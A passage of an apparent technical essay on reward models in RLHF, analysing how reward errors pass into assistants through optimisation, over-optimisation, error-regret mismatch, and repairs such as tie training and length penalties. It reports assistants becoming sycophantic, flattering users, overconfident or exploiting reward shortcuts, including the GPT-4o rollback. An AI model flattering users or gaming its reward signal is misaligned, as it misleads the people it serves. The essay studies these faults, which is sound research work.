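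Elle tried adding a description of a demographic group to the prompt, for instance telling the model to answer as a woman. This had little effect, and the models usually matched the group's opinions better without the description. Two of the seven models clearly preferred stereotypes on StereoSet, while several others showed no clear preference.

### One score for people who disagree

Even a reward model with no stereotypes can't satisfy everyone if groups want different things. If 80% of people prefer answer A to answer B and the other 20% prefer B, a reward model that scores A higher correctly predicts every choice in the majority and none in the minority. A model that can't tell who is asking can be equally accurate for both groups only by picking at random, which would make it 50% accurate for each and lower its overall accuracy from 80% to 50%.

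Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this a problem of hidden context, which is anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't in the reward model's input. They imagine an assistant that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and aren't interested in the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. Training on their feedback teaches the assistant to mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly but harms the students who need the money.

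They also proved that in such cases, a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss ranks answers by Borda count if it has unlimited data and every pair of answers is equally likely to come up. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that people prefer it to each of the other answers. The next table uses invented values for the college example, with 80% high-income students and 20% low-income students.

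| Subject of the answer | Value to a high-income student | Value to a low-income student | Average value | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pell Grant | 1 | 20 | 4.8 | 0.2 |
| Essay tips | 3 | 2 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| Campus visits | 2 | 1 | 1.8 | 0.4 |

The reward model would rank the Pell Grant answer last, although it has the highest average value. Each comparison records which answer a student preferred, but not that the grant was worth 20 to some students and essay tips only 2. The example assumes that students always choose the answer worth more to them. If they made mistakes more often when two answers were close in value, the data would contain some information about how strong their preferences were.

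Majority preference can be a fair way to settle a disagreement. How much an answer is worth to each person is hard to measure, and counting people equally has its own claim to fairness. The prompt may also reveal context that would otherwise be hidden. For example, a reward model can learn to score the Pell Grant answer higher when a student mentions a low family income. Elle's results suggest that developers can't count on a model to do this unless they train it to.

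One remedy is to predict a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single number. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on HH-RLHF, where the range revealed conflicts between helpfulness and harmlessness. Penalising answers with uncertain scores made the model much less likely to favour harmful answers produced by jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around safety training.

That kind of caution may not help a minority, though, because detecting a disagreement doesn't settle whose preference should count. The values for the Pell Grant answer range from 1 to 20, so a cautious rule could reject it as well.

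Developers could instead train a separate reward model for each group. This would preserve the disagreement, but they would have to choose a rule for combining the scores. In the college example, a rule that picks the highest average value selects the Pell Grant answer. A rule that maximizes the worst-off group's value selects essay tips, because the lowest value for that answer is 2, compared with 1 for each of the others. Song and colleagues describe a family of methods, including MaxMin-RLHF, that take their idea of fairness from social choice theory, the study of how to combine people's preferences into one decision.

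If the assistant knows who is asking, it can tell low-income students about the grant and give other students essay tips. Its reward model will then fail the test of unchanged scores, as it should in this case, because mentioning a family's income will change which answer scores higher. But if users don't mention their circumstances, the assistant has to guess them and could rely on stereotypes.

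These remedies limit where the fifth premise applies. The difficulty comes from giving a response the same score for every user, and a discriminative reward model can avoid that if its input includes information about the user. However, *PAFO* (2026) reports that on one dataset, all three personalisation methods it examined were substantially less accurate for people with uncommon preferences. It proposes training a specialised version of the reward model for each group and then combining what these versions learn into one model. This requires group labels only during training, but a small group still supplies few preference pairs, so a model may memorise them.

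## Whether the faults reach the chat assistant

The sixth premise is that optimisation passes a reward model's faults on to the assistant, because the assistant learns whatever earns a high score. A reward model that overrates flattery does harm only when developers use its scores to train an assistant or choose its answers. The amount of harm depends on how hard they optimise and how often the starting model already flatters.

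### How training enlarges a small error

Developers usually train the policy to maximise

average reward − β × KL divergence

The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model. It is the average of ln(new probability / starting probability) over the answers the policy gives. The number β is the price of moving, and it plays the same role as in DPO. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the policy that maximises this quantity. For each prompt,

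new probability is proportional to starting probability × exp(reward / β)

Their β is the inverse of this one, so their version multiplies the reward by β. Real training only approximates this solution.

Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a poem, and the assistant has only two possible answers, one flattering and one plain. The starting model gives the flattering answer with probability 0.1, or odds of 1 to 9. The answers are equally good, but the reward model scores the flattering one 0.64 higher. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that margin corresponds to a predicted 65% chance that people would choose the flattering answer, so the error is modest. Training multiplies the odds of flattery by exp(0.64 / β).

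| β | Multiplier | New probability of flattery | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| 0.2 | 24.5 | 0.73 | 1.13 |
| 0.1 | 602 | 0.985 | 2.19 |

With β at 0.1, a 65% preference for flattery makes the assistant flatter almost every time. That preference corresponds to a score gap of 0.64, and some measured errors are larger. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy found that invented details raised Skywork-Llama-8B's scores by an average of 2.52 points. If the developers used the scores without rescaling them, an error of that size would raise the flattering answer's probability from 0.1 to 0.58 even with β at 1.

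The penalty does limit drift, most effectively toward answers that the starting model almost never gives. With β at 0.1, an answer that starts at a probability of 1 in 100,000 reaches only 0.6%, but one that starts at 1 in 1,000 reaches 38%. The penalty applies equally to good and bad changes, so developers who raise β to prevent flattery give up some improvement elsewhere. The average KL divergence is also a poor way to detect flattery. If flattery is an option for only 1% of prompts, near-certain flattery on those prompts adds about 0.02 to the average.

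Shapira and colleagues also prove a general rule that flattery increases if exp(reward / β) has a higher average among the starting model's flattering answers than among its other answers. When optimisation is weak, this is roughly a comparison of the two groups' average rewards. When it is strong, a few extreme scores can decide the outcome. Suppose every flattering answer scores 1, while the others score 0 except for one in a hundred that scores 10. With β at 10 (weaker optimisation), the averages of exp(reward / β) are 1.11 for flattery and 1.02 for the rest, so flattery increases. With β at 1 (stronger optimisation), they are 2.7 and 221, so it decreases. The same arithmetic applies to any fault, so a rare answer with a greatly inflated score may matter little when optimisation is weak but dominate as it strengthens.

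A reward model can also affect answers when it isn't used to train the policy. In best-of-N sampling, the assistant writes N answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. In the poem example, a flattering answer wins whenever there is one, so the probability that the chosen answer is flattering is 1 − 0.9^N, or 34% for four answers and 81% for sixteen. The size of the error makes no difference, because only the order of the scores matters.

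### Over-optimisation

In the poem example, the two answers were equally good by assumption, so more flattery did not lower quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how quality changes as optimisation continues. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT in place of human raters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of the pairs and then optimised a policy against the proxies.

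The gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the proxy score went on rising. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that two formulas fitted the gold score well:

best-of-N sampling: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × ln d)

The number a describes the early gain and b the later loss. In the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons produced better gold scores. A larger policy did not over-optimise more than a smaller one.

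In these experiments, the KL penalty worked like stopping training early. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, with or without the penalty. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be sensitive to training settings.

The researchers did not show that shortcuts caused the decline, because they didn't examine which features of the answers the proxies overrated. The gold standard was also a reward model, so if it shared a shortcut with the proxies, a policy that exploited the shortcut would appear to improve.

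The decline also isn't specific to discriminative reward models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods. The study used GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. Models with less capacity relied more on simple features such as length, and correcting for length did not stop the decline.

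#### How far more data help

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. They repeated the gold-model experiment with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The gain in true reward was roughly proportional to

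√(the smaller of K and ln M)

where K is the KL divergence that the developers allow and M is the number of comparisons. Once K exceeds ln M, moving further from the starting model brings no more benefit and risks over-optimisation. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles ln M, so it raises the ceiling on the gain by only 41%.

Aouad and colleagues derived this law from a simple model in which each answer's quality is independent of every other's. A reward model in this setting has no features to generalise from, so it cannot learn shortcuts. Limited data alone can cap the benefit of optimisation, so a plateau in an assistant's quality is not in itself a sign of shortcut learning.

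#### Noise and systematic error

The same law held when Aouad and colleagues made the labels noisy, which supports a common objection to the sixth premise, that policies can improve under quite crude rewards. Gao and colleagues offer a reason. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution. The expected true score then rises with the proxy score, in the proportion

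variance of true score / (variance of true score + variance of noise)

If the noise varies as much as true quality does, a policy gains an average of one point of true quality for every two points of proxy score. Such noise slows improvement but never reverses it, so Gao and colleagues conclude that something else must have contributed to the decline they saw.

Shortcut errors differ from random ones because they follow a pattern. Two reward models might each judge about 75% of pairs correctly, with one making its mistakes at random and the other making them whenever the worse answer is longer. A policy can't learn to trigger random mistakes, but it can learn to write longer answers, and the second model will then be wrong far more than 25% of the time.

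This is one reason a reward model's accuracy only loosely predicts the quality of the resulting policy. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that proxies with the same loss on new pairs were equally robust to optimisation, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on. But all their proxies used the same architecture and learned from the same gold model, so they probably made similar kinds of mistakes. A reward model with a mediocre benchmark score may still produce a good assistant if its errors concern answers that the policy rarely gives.

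### Why a low average error is not enough

In ordinary machine learning, a model with a low error on its training data usually has a low error on new data from the same source. Reward training changes the source, because the policy moves towards answers that were rare in the reward model's training data. In a summary of their paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Lukas Fluri and colleagues (2025) ask when a low average error still guarantees a good policy. They measure the policy by its regret, which runs from 0 for the best possible policy to 1 for the worst.

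Their main example is a chatbot that should refuse to explain how to build a bomb. A harmful explanation can come in many styles, including one with a cat emoji in place of every space. Suppose harmful answers in that style make up 1 in 10,000 of the training answers. A reward model could be right about everything else and still score these answers just above a refusal. Its average error would be about 0.01% of the range of rewards, but the policy with the highest score would give the harmful answer in that style.

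Fluri and colleagues call this error-regret mismatch. They prove that it can happen whenever the answers of some bad policy make up a smaller share of the data than the error the developers tolerate. Collecting more examples of one harmful style doesn't necessarily help. If the developers tolerate an average error of 1% and there are a hundred harmful styles with no answers in common, at least one style must make up 1% of the data or less, so no dataset is safe by Fluri and colleagues' definition.

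If every possible answer has some chance of appearing in the training data, a low enough average error guarantees low regret, but the rarer the rarest answer is, the lower the error must be. If that answer makes up one in a million training examples and regret has to stay below 0.1, the average error can be no more than about a ten-millionth of the reward range. Most of the answers a language model could write are far rarer than one in a million.

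If training penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point, a dataset with full coverage and a reward model with a tiny error are enough to guarantee that training will improve on the starting model, unless that model was already optimal. For training without a penalty, Fluri and colleagues also found an exact test of whether a dataset is safe, but using it requires already knowing the true reward.

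The KL penalty doesn't remove the problem at realistic error levels. Fluri and colleagues prove that RLHF can still produce a bad policy if, for every prompt, there is a bad answer that the starting model is sufficiently unlikely to give. The penalty works best against unlikely answers, but the proof allows the reward model's mistakes on them to be very large. With β at 0.1, an answer with a starting probability of one in a million needs a score advantage of about 1.4 points to reach a probability of 50%, and with β at 1 it needs about 14. The rarer an answer is, the less its score affects the training error, so the data do little to rule out a large mistake on it.

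These results concern the worst reward model that fits the data, and ordinary training doesn't select for the worst one. Fluri and colleagues expect deep learning to do better and describe their results as weak evidence about current methods. Audits of public reward models better show which mistakes training produces in practice. Skywork-Llama-8B, for example, overrates text with triple spaces, but nobody has shown that a policy trained against it starts to write them.

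### Trustworthiness after preference training

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, tested four language models before and after each stage of training them as assistants. The models had 1.4 to 7 billion parameters, and the training data were about 100,000 preference pairs from HH-RLHF. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers, then trained one copy with DPO and another with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. PPO used a separate reward model that ranked 69% of new pairs correctly.

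| Quality | What the researchers measured | Overall change | Stage responsible for most of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Most toxic of five continuations of a sentence | None that was clear | – |
| Stereotypes | Share of 1,152 stereotyped statements the model agreed with | From under 40% to over 80% | Fine-tuning |
| Ethics | Share of 983 wrong actions the model failed to call wrong | From 56.8% to 38.3% (PPO) or 40.3% (DPO) | Both |
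| Truthfulness | Accuracy on 817 multiple-choice questions | Down by an average of 25% | Fine-tuning |
| Privacy | How often the model revealed information it should have kept private | Up by an average of 12% | PPO or DPO |

Three of the five qualities got worse, which seems to support the sixth premise. But most of the damage to truthfulness and most of the increase in stereotyping came from fine-tuning on preferred answers, which doesn't involve a reward model. Fine-tuning also taught the models to imitate toxic language, because 5.7% of the preferred answers were highly toxic. Among the rejected answers, 8.6% were highly toxic, so later training on comparisons pushed the models back towards less toxic language.

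Leaking private information is the fault most likely to have come through the reward. In the privacy test, a user gives the assistant a piece of personal information, tells it to keep the information private, and then asks for it. Li and colleagues suggest that the preference pairs about helpfulness taught the models to comply with the latest request. That would match the bias towards compliance that Verhoeven and colleagues found in the PRISM dataset, but Li and colleagues didn't check whether their reward model had this bias. Leakage also increased under DPO, which doesn't use a separate reward model, so the preference data may be the cause in both cases.

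The researchers estimated how much each training pair contributed to the changes using influence functions, which approximate how a model's loss would change if one example had more weight. They then picked out some pairs that seemed likely to do harm, and the estimates for these mostly matched their intuition. A stronger test would be to remove the pairs with the highest estimates, retrain the reward model and the assistant, and see whether the fault disappears.

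The improvement in ethics is this study's best example of an assistant getting better under a crude reward, since the reward model was wrong about almost a third of pairs, but it may only reflect a greater readiness to say yes. Every action in the ethics test was wrong, so the right answer to "Is this against human morality?" was always yes. A model that had merely become readier to say yes would also agree with more stereotypes, which is what happened. Li and colleagues suggest that the models did so because training had made them more sycophantic. Adding harmless actions to the test would show whether the models had learned to tell right from wrong.

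### Sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues tested whether a reward model's preference for agreement changes the answers people would see. They used prompts in which a user suggests a wrong answer to a factual question or challenges a correct one. In one prompt, the user asks "Can muscle turn into fat if you don't exercise?" and guesses yes. For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Three public reward models, with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers.

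On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the answers that agreed with the user scored higher on average, which Shapira and colleagues call positive reward tilt. The three reward models had similar rates despite their different sizes. These models are small and fairly old, but Fein and colleagues found that newer models also switched to a user's wrong answer in 24–58% of cases.

Next, the researchers used best-of-N sampling, in which the reward model chose the best of N answers from a different language model. As N grew, the chosen answers became more sycophantic on prompts with positive tilt and less sycophantic on prompts with negative tilt. Only N changed between these runs, so this is good evidence that the reward model's scores caused the shift. The results also show that optimisation passes on a reward model's merits as well as its faults. On the 60–70% of prompts without positive tilt, the reward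 model's average scores did not favour agreement.

The evidence for full training is weaker. A publicly available assistant trained with PPO was more sycophantic than the model it started from, but Shapira and colleagues don't say that its developers used any of the three reward models. The result fits the theory, but it doesn't show what made the assistant more sycophantic.

#### Is the tilt a shortcut?

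The experiment doesn't establish that the tilt comes from a shortcut. The researchers produced the two sets of answers by telling the language model either to support the user or to put accuracy first. The supportive answers may also have been more confident or encouraging, and the reward models may have rewarded those qualities instead. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

The tilt could also accurately reflect what raters like. Shapira and colleagues prove that a reward model with unlimited data and capacity favours agreement on average if and only if raters do, provided that the Bradley-Terry formula describes the raters correctly. The right measure of the raters' preference is the average log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that an agreeing answer beats a correcting one. This average can be negative even when agreement wins most comparisons. For example,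 if 80% of agreeing answers beat a correction 65% of the time and the other 20% beat it only 5% of the time, agreement wins 53% of comparisons, but the average log-odds are −0.09, so the reward model would slightly favour correction.

Shapira and colleagues conclude that sycophancy comes from people's preferences, not from a failure of reward modelling. If they are right, this is a problem for safety, but it gives little support to an argument about shortcuts and memorisation.

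They also conjecture that the problem is worse when the person who writes a prompt also judges the answers, because that person may believe the mistake in the prompt. The same person does both in the PRISM and Community Alignment datasets, yet Verhoeven and colleagues found that sycophancy had little effect on their reward models. Testing the conjecture would require a second group of people to judge the same answers.

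### Cases from deployed assistants

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days after completing the rollout. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI first attributed this to focusing too much on short-term feedback, in a statement quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on its community forum.

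OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and the other changes had each looked beneficial on their own, but OpenAI's early assessment is that together they weakened the influence of the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI doesn't report an experiment that removed one change at a time.

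A reward model is therefore often one signal among several, and another signal can counteract its faults, depending on how the signals are weighted. Suppose one signal overrates the flattering answer to the poem by 0.64 and a second underrates it by the same amount. With equal weights the errors cancel, and the assistant still gives the flattering answer 10% of the time. With β at 0.1, that share rises to 29% if the first signal has 60% of the weight, and to 59% if it has 70%. A modest change in the weights can cause a large change in behaviour, much as OpenAI describes.

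The case shows how a fault in a reward signal could reach millions of people, but it is weak evidence against discriminative reward models specifically. Thumbs-up ratings are not preference pairs, and OpenAI doesn't say what kind of model produced the primary signal, the one that helped. The new signal may also have accurately measured what users liked in the moment.

The failure of OpenAI's tests bears more on the fourth premise. The new version did well in the standard evaluations, and users in a trial liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy among its launch checks and released the update anyway.

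#### Goblins

A more trivial fault is easier to trace. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175%. The habit was concentrated in the "Nerdy" personality, an optional style that accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of mentions of goblins. This style produced about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

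OpenAI compared answers to the same tasks with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward signal for the Nerdy personality tended to score the answers with those words higher. The company applied this signal only when the instructions asked for the Nerdy style, but during training the words also became more common without those instructions, by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI thinks the habit spread further when it reused the models' own answers as fine-tuning examples. GPT-5.5, which never launched with the Nerdy personality, still mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4.

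This looks very much like a shortcut. The signal was supposed to reward a playful style, and mentions of goblins came with that style without making the answers better. The evidence that the signal caused the habit is strong but incomplete, because OpenAI doesn't describe an otherwise identical training run without it. OpenAI has since removed the signal and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause.

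The fault in the reward signal spread beyond the kind of prompt that the signal covered, which a developer might not expect. A preference for flattery in creative writing, for example, could perhaps affect medical advice, although the spread of one verbal habit is weak evidence for that.

OpenAI doesn't say whether the Nerdy signal came from a reward model trained on human preferences, and didn't trace the fault to particular training examples. None of the studies of assistants follows a memorised artefact from a preference dataset, through a reward model, to an assistant's behaviour. The PRISM dataset would allow such a test. Researchers could train one reward model on pairs in which different chat models wrote the two answers, and another on an equal number of pairs in which the same model wrote both. They could then train two copies of an assistant, one against each reward model, and check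 whether only the first copy drifts towards the style of the most popular chat models.

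## Removing shortcuts, and testing whether it worked

The argument's conclusion might not hold if developers repaired their reward models. Published repairs change the training data, the training objective or the finished model, and many of them clearly weaken the shortcut they target. But an assistant trained against the repaired reward model may learn to exploit another weakness, so developers need to test both the reward model and the assistant.

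### Adding ties to the training data

A tie is a pair of answers that are equally good but differ in a shortcut feature. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, make one by taking the preferred answer from an ordinary pair and changing only the shortcut, for example by deleting its emojis. They then label one of the two versions as the winner at random. If p is the probability the model gives to one version winning, the average loss for the tie is

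−½ × [ln p + ln(1 − p)]

The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when both versions have the same score and p is one half. If the model scores one version 2 points higher, p is 0.88 and the loss is 1.13, so training pulls the two scores together.

Ties about length would lower the length weight in the 100-pair example. But each tie contains unique wording, so a model with memory features can store a correction for that tie and keep some of its length weight. The table shows the solution that training approaches when we add ties whose answers differ in length by 1. We rescale the solution so that every original pair has a margin of 1.

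| Ties added | Quality weight | Length weight | Margin of a new ordinary pair | Margin of a new exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.68 | 0.73 | 0.81 | −0.64 |
| 100 | 2.91 | 0.34 | 0.49 | −0.19 |
| 300 | 3.47 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 3.81 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.13 |

The model needs more than 280 ties, for only 100 original pairs, before it ranks new exceptions correctly.

Because training on so many extra pairs takes a lot of compute, Moya and colleagues looked for the most useful ties. A tie has no effect if the model already scores both versions equally. Otherwise, the strength of its push is the distance between p and one half, which is 0.38 for a margin of 2 but only 0.05 for a margin of 0.2.

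Training on ties can also reduce one bias while worsening another. Suppose a model wrongly adds 2 points for length and wrongly subtracts 1 point for headings, and the longer version in a tie also has headings. Training shrinks the 1-point margin by lowering both weights, which reduces the bias towards length but worsens the bias against headings.

Predicting the direction requires estimating how all the model's weights would respond to the tie. Moya and colleagues proved that, under simplifying assumptions about how ties vary, developers who know only the margins should pick the ties with the largest margins. Developers can find these ties just by scoring the answers.

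The researchers tested the rule by training a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on two controlled tasks. In a hotel task, details such as the building's age were associated with better hotels in the training data but with worse ones in the test. In a safety task, the safe answer usually had more emojis than the unsafe one in training, but fewer in the test. With 500 ties chosen by margin, the model ranked 92.1% of hotel pairs and 68.4% of safety pairs correctly, compared with 74.6% and 59.3% with 500 random ties. The rule also helped a small neural reward model trained on artificial data, where 500 selected ties worked better than 1,500 random ones.

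Even with the selected ties, the Llama model ranked nearly a third of the safety pairs wrongly. The researchers had also added the emojis themselves, so they knew what to remove and could remove it cleanly. Shortening a real answer, by contrast, might delete a warning, and training on a tie would then teach the model that the warning was worth nothing. Although DPO trains a policy, these results measure how the policy ranked answers it was given, not what it wrote.

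### Changing how much each pair counts

*Patterning in Practice* keeps the original pairs and changes their weights. The researchers first train a reward model in the usual way, then sample many slightly altered versions of the finished network. For each version, they record the loss on every training pair and on RM-Bench's Easy, Normal and Hard comparisons. If the versions that do better on a particular pair also tend to do better on Hard comparisons, giving that pair more weight should improve the model's Hard accuracy. The researchers measure this as

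susceptibility = −covariance(benchmark loss, pair's loss − average training loss)

A negative value means that more weight on the pair should lower the benchmark loss. The researchers chose the changes they wanted in the benchmark losses, calculated weights that should approximately produce them, and trained a new reward model with those weights. They aimed for better results on Hard comparisons and worse results on Easy ones, because a model that relies on style does too well when the right answer also has the style it rewards.

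The table gives the accuracy of the Gemma 2 9B reward model, averaged over five training runs. The broad target used the three difficulty levels, while the detailed target also separated RM-Bench's five subject areas.

| Training | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% | 77.4% |
| Broad target | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% | 76.0% |
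| Detailed target | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 68.6% | 73.1% |

The broad target reduced the gap between Easy and Hard from 45 points to 17. Accuracy on Normal comparisons, where both answers have the same style, hardly changed, so the model relied less on style without getting better at judging content. RM-Bench also favors this method because it supplied the target. On RewardBench 2, which did not supply the target, accuracy fell by 1.4 points with the broad target and 4.3 points with the detailed one.

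Developers can use this method without naming a shortcut, but they need a benchmark on which the shortcut fails, and someone has to suspect the shortcut to build one. The weights calculated for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma also worked on the 2-billion and 27-billion versions, and partly on a Llama model. This suggests they reflect something about the data and not just quirks of one network. The main results are all benchmark accuracies, so they don't show how a policy would behave.

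### Training scores to ignore a feature

Other methods change the training objective. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, aim for counterfactual invariance, which means that a score stays the same when only an irrelevant feature changes. They add a penalty to the loss that grows when the network represents, for example, short and long answers differently. Ye and colleagues have a related method for handling several shortcuts together, called PRISM (not to be confused with the PRISM dataset). Both groups also trained policies against their reward models, which is a better check than benchmark accuracy alone.

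With either method, developers have to decide which features are irrelevant. In the 100-pair example, forcing the length weight to zero works well. The quality weight rises to 4, and new pairs of both kinds get a margin of 0.2. But length is irrelevant there only because we defined it that way. Where length carries useful information, the same penalty removes that information.

*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) adds pairs in which one answer was written for a different prompt, so the feature doesn't have to be named. That answer always loses, however long or well formatted it is, so features unrelated to the prompt stop predicting the label in these pairs. Lamparth and colleagues note that the method's theoretical guarantee relies on assumptions about what causes people's preferences, which preference data can't confirm. In practice, an answer to the wrong question is easy to spot,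 so a reward model could learn to reject such answers and still favour length whenever both answers are on topic.

### Correcting a finished reward model

Fein and colleagues remove a feature's direction from the network's internal representation, a method they call mechanistic reward shaping. It needs no retraining, but developers have to name the feature first, and the method works better for length than for sycophancy.

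A simpler correction adjusts only the scores. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang et al., 2025) fits a smooth curve to the relationship between length and score across many answers, then subtracts it from the scores. Lamparth and colleagues applied this method to five reward models, using prompts from AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions. The average size of the correlation between length and score fell from 0.316 to 0.037, so the correction appears to have worked.

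But that correlation is across answers to different prompts. When the researchers compared answers to the same prompt, all four newer reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction, and in three of them this bias was larger than the original bias.

Suppose, for example, that a reward model has no length bias, but answers to hard questions are longer and get higher scores.

| Question | Length of answer (words) | Original score | Score after correction |
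|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Easy | 100 | 1 | 0 |
| Hard | 350 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Hard | 400 | 4 | 0 |

Across all four answers, the score rises by about 1 point for every 100 words. Subtracting that amount removes the overall correlation, but the shorter answer to each question now scores half a point higher than the longer one. A policy responds to differences between answers to the same prompt, so it can exploit this new bias toward shorter answers.

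Lamparth and colleagues also tested both corrections with best-of-N sampling. Fein and colleagues' correction improved the chosen answers for four of the five reward models. Huang and colleagues' method improved some results on AlpacaEval and worsened others, and accuracy on one maths test was 3.6 points lower after correction.

### A length penalty that made answers overconfident

Removing one bias can also strengthen another, which Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution. They demonstrated it by training a 3-billion-parameter Llama assistant against Skywork-Llama-8B. They subtracted a length penalty from each score:

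adjusted score = reward-model score − λ × number of tokens / 100

The researchers set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and trained four assistants at each setting. With λ at 8, an answer that is 100 tokens (words or parts of words) longer loses 8 points. The table compares the assistants trained with no penalty to those trained with the largest penalty.

| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
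| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 56% | 41% |

TriviaQA is a set of factual questions that the assistant answers in its own words. In the third row, 0.5 would mean that stated confidence didn't predict whether an answer was right, and 1 would mean that it predicted this perfectly. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have concluded that the penalty worked.

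The penalty caused the change, because the assistants trained without it kept their original confidence and accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging because phrases such as "I'm not entirely sure" take up tokens. Skywork-Llama-8B already scores hedged answers lower, so the reward model and the penalty both pushed the assistant away from hedging.

The experiment is weaker evidence about repairs in general, partly because it involved only one assistant and one reward model. Fein and colleagues had found almost no correlation between length and Skywork-Llama-8B's scores on ordinary maths answers, and the model was, if anything, biased against long correct ones. The penalty may therefore have been a large correction for a bias the model barely had. A penalty matched to a measured bias might do less damage. Shorter responses also leave less room to recall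 relevant facts before settling on an answer, which could explain the fall in TriviaQA accuracy more directly than misplaced confidence does.

Lamparth and colleagues found that length could also be tied to sycophancy. They examined 14,375 answers from eight chat models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Reddit users had judged the writer to be at fault in every case. Answers that took the writer's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after allowing for differences between models and posts. A length penalty might therefore encourage sycophancy. In the training experiment, though, the assistants didn't become significantly more sycophantic, so suppressing one feature doesn't necessarily increase another, even when the two are correlated.

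### What can happen after a correction

Developers usually estimate a bias on a fixed collection of answers and then check the correction on a similar one. But the policy is trained on the corrected scores and writes different answers. Lamparth and colleagues call this the measurement-versus-optimization gap. A correction can entirely remove the link between length and score in the test answers while the policy moves towards answers where other features matter more.

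They classify a correction by comparing a policy trained against the original reward model with one trained against the corrected version. They check whether the answers improved by the true standard, and whether any shortcut feature other than the target changed.

| Quality of the policy's answers | No other shortcut feature changes | Another shortcut feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Improves | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
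| Stays the same | No useful effect | Neutral substitution |
| Gets worse | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The length-penalty experiment belongs in the bottom right cell if TriviaQA accuracy is a fair measure of quality. The choice of cell can also depend on which answers developers used to estimate the bias. For example, a length correction based on human judgements may differ from one based on a language model's judgements and belong in a different cell.

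The right-hand column includes changes in either direction. If a length correction also makes an assistant less overconfident, that counts as contaminated success, although most developers would welcome it. A result under "Another shortcut feature changes" is therefore a reason to look more closely, but not always a fault.

### Why no score on the test answers can settle it

Lamparth and colleagues prove that even a perfect benchmark can't always distinguish these outcomes if it uses only a fixed set of test answers. They construct four cases that have the same reward model, correction and test answers, and differ only in the starting model. Each case has a different outcome.

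Suppose answers vary in length, confidence and accuracy, each measured on a scale where the starting model averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1. Only accuracy makes an answer better, but the original reward model uses all three features:

original score = length + confidence + accuracy

corrected score = confidence + accuracy

When features follow a normal distribution, training with β at 1 raises each feature's average by the sum of its correlations with every feature in the score, including its correlation of 1 with itself. Suppose that in the starting model's answers, accuracy has a correlation of 0.25 with length and none with confidence. Training on the original score raises average accuracy by 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, while training on the corrected score raises it by only 1. The gain is smaller because the starting model's longer answers tended to be more accurate, so rewarding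 length had indirectly improved accuracy.

The table applies this calculation to four starting models. It reverses the sign of one correlation in the original proof, so that shorter answers are more confident, as in the experiment.

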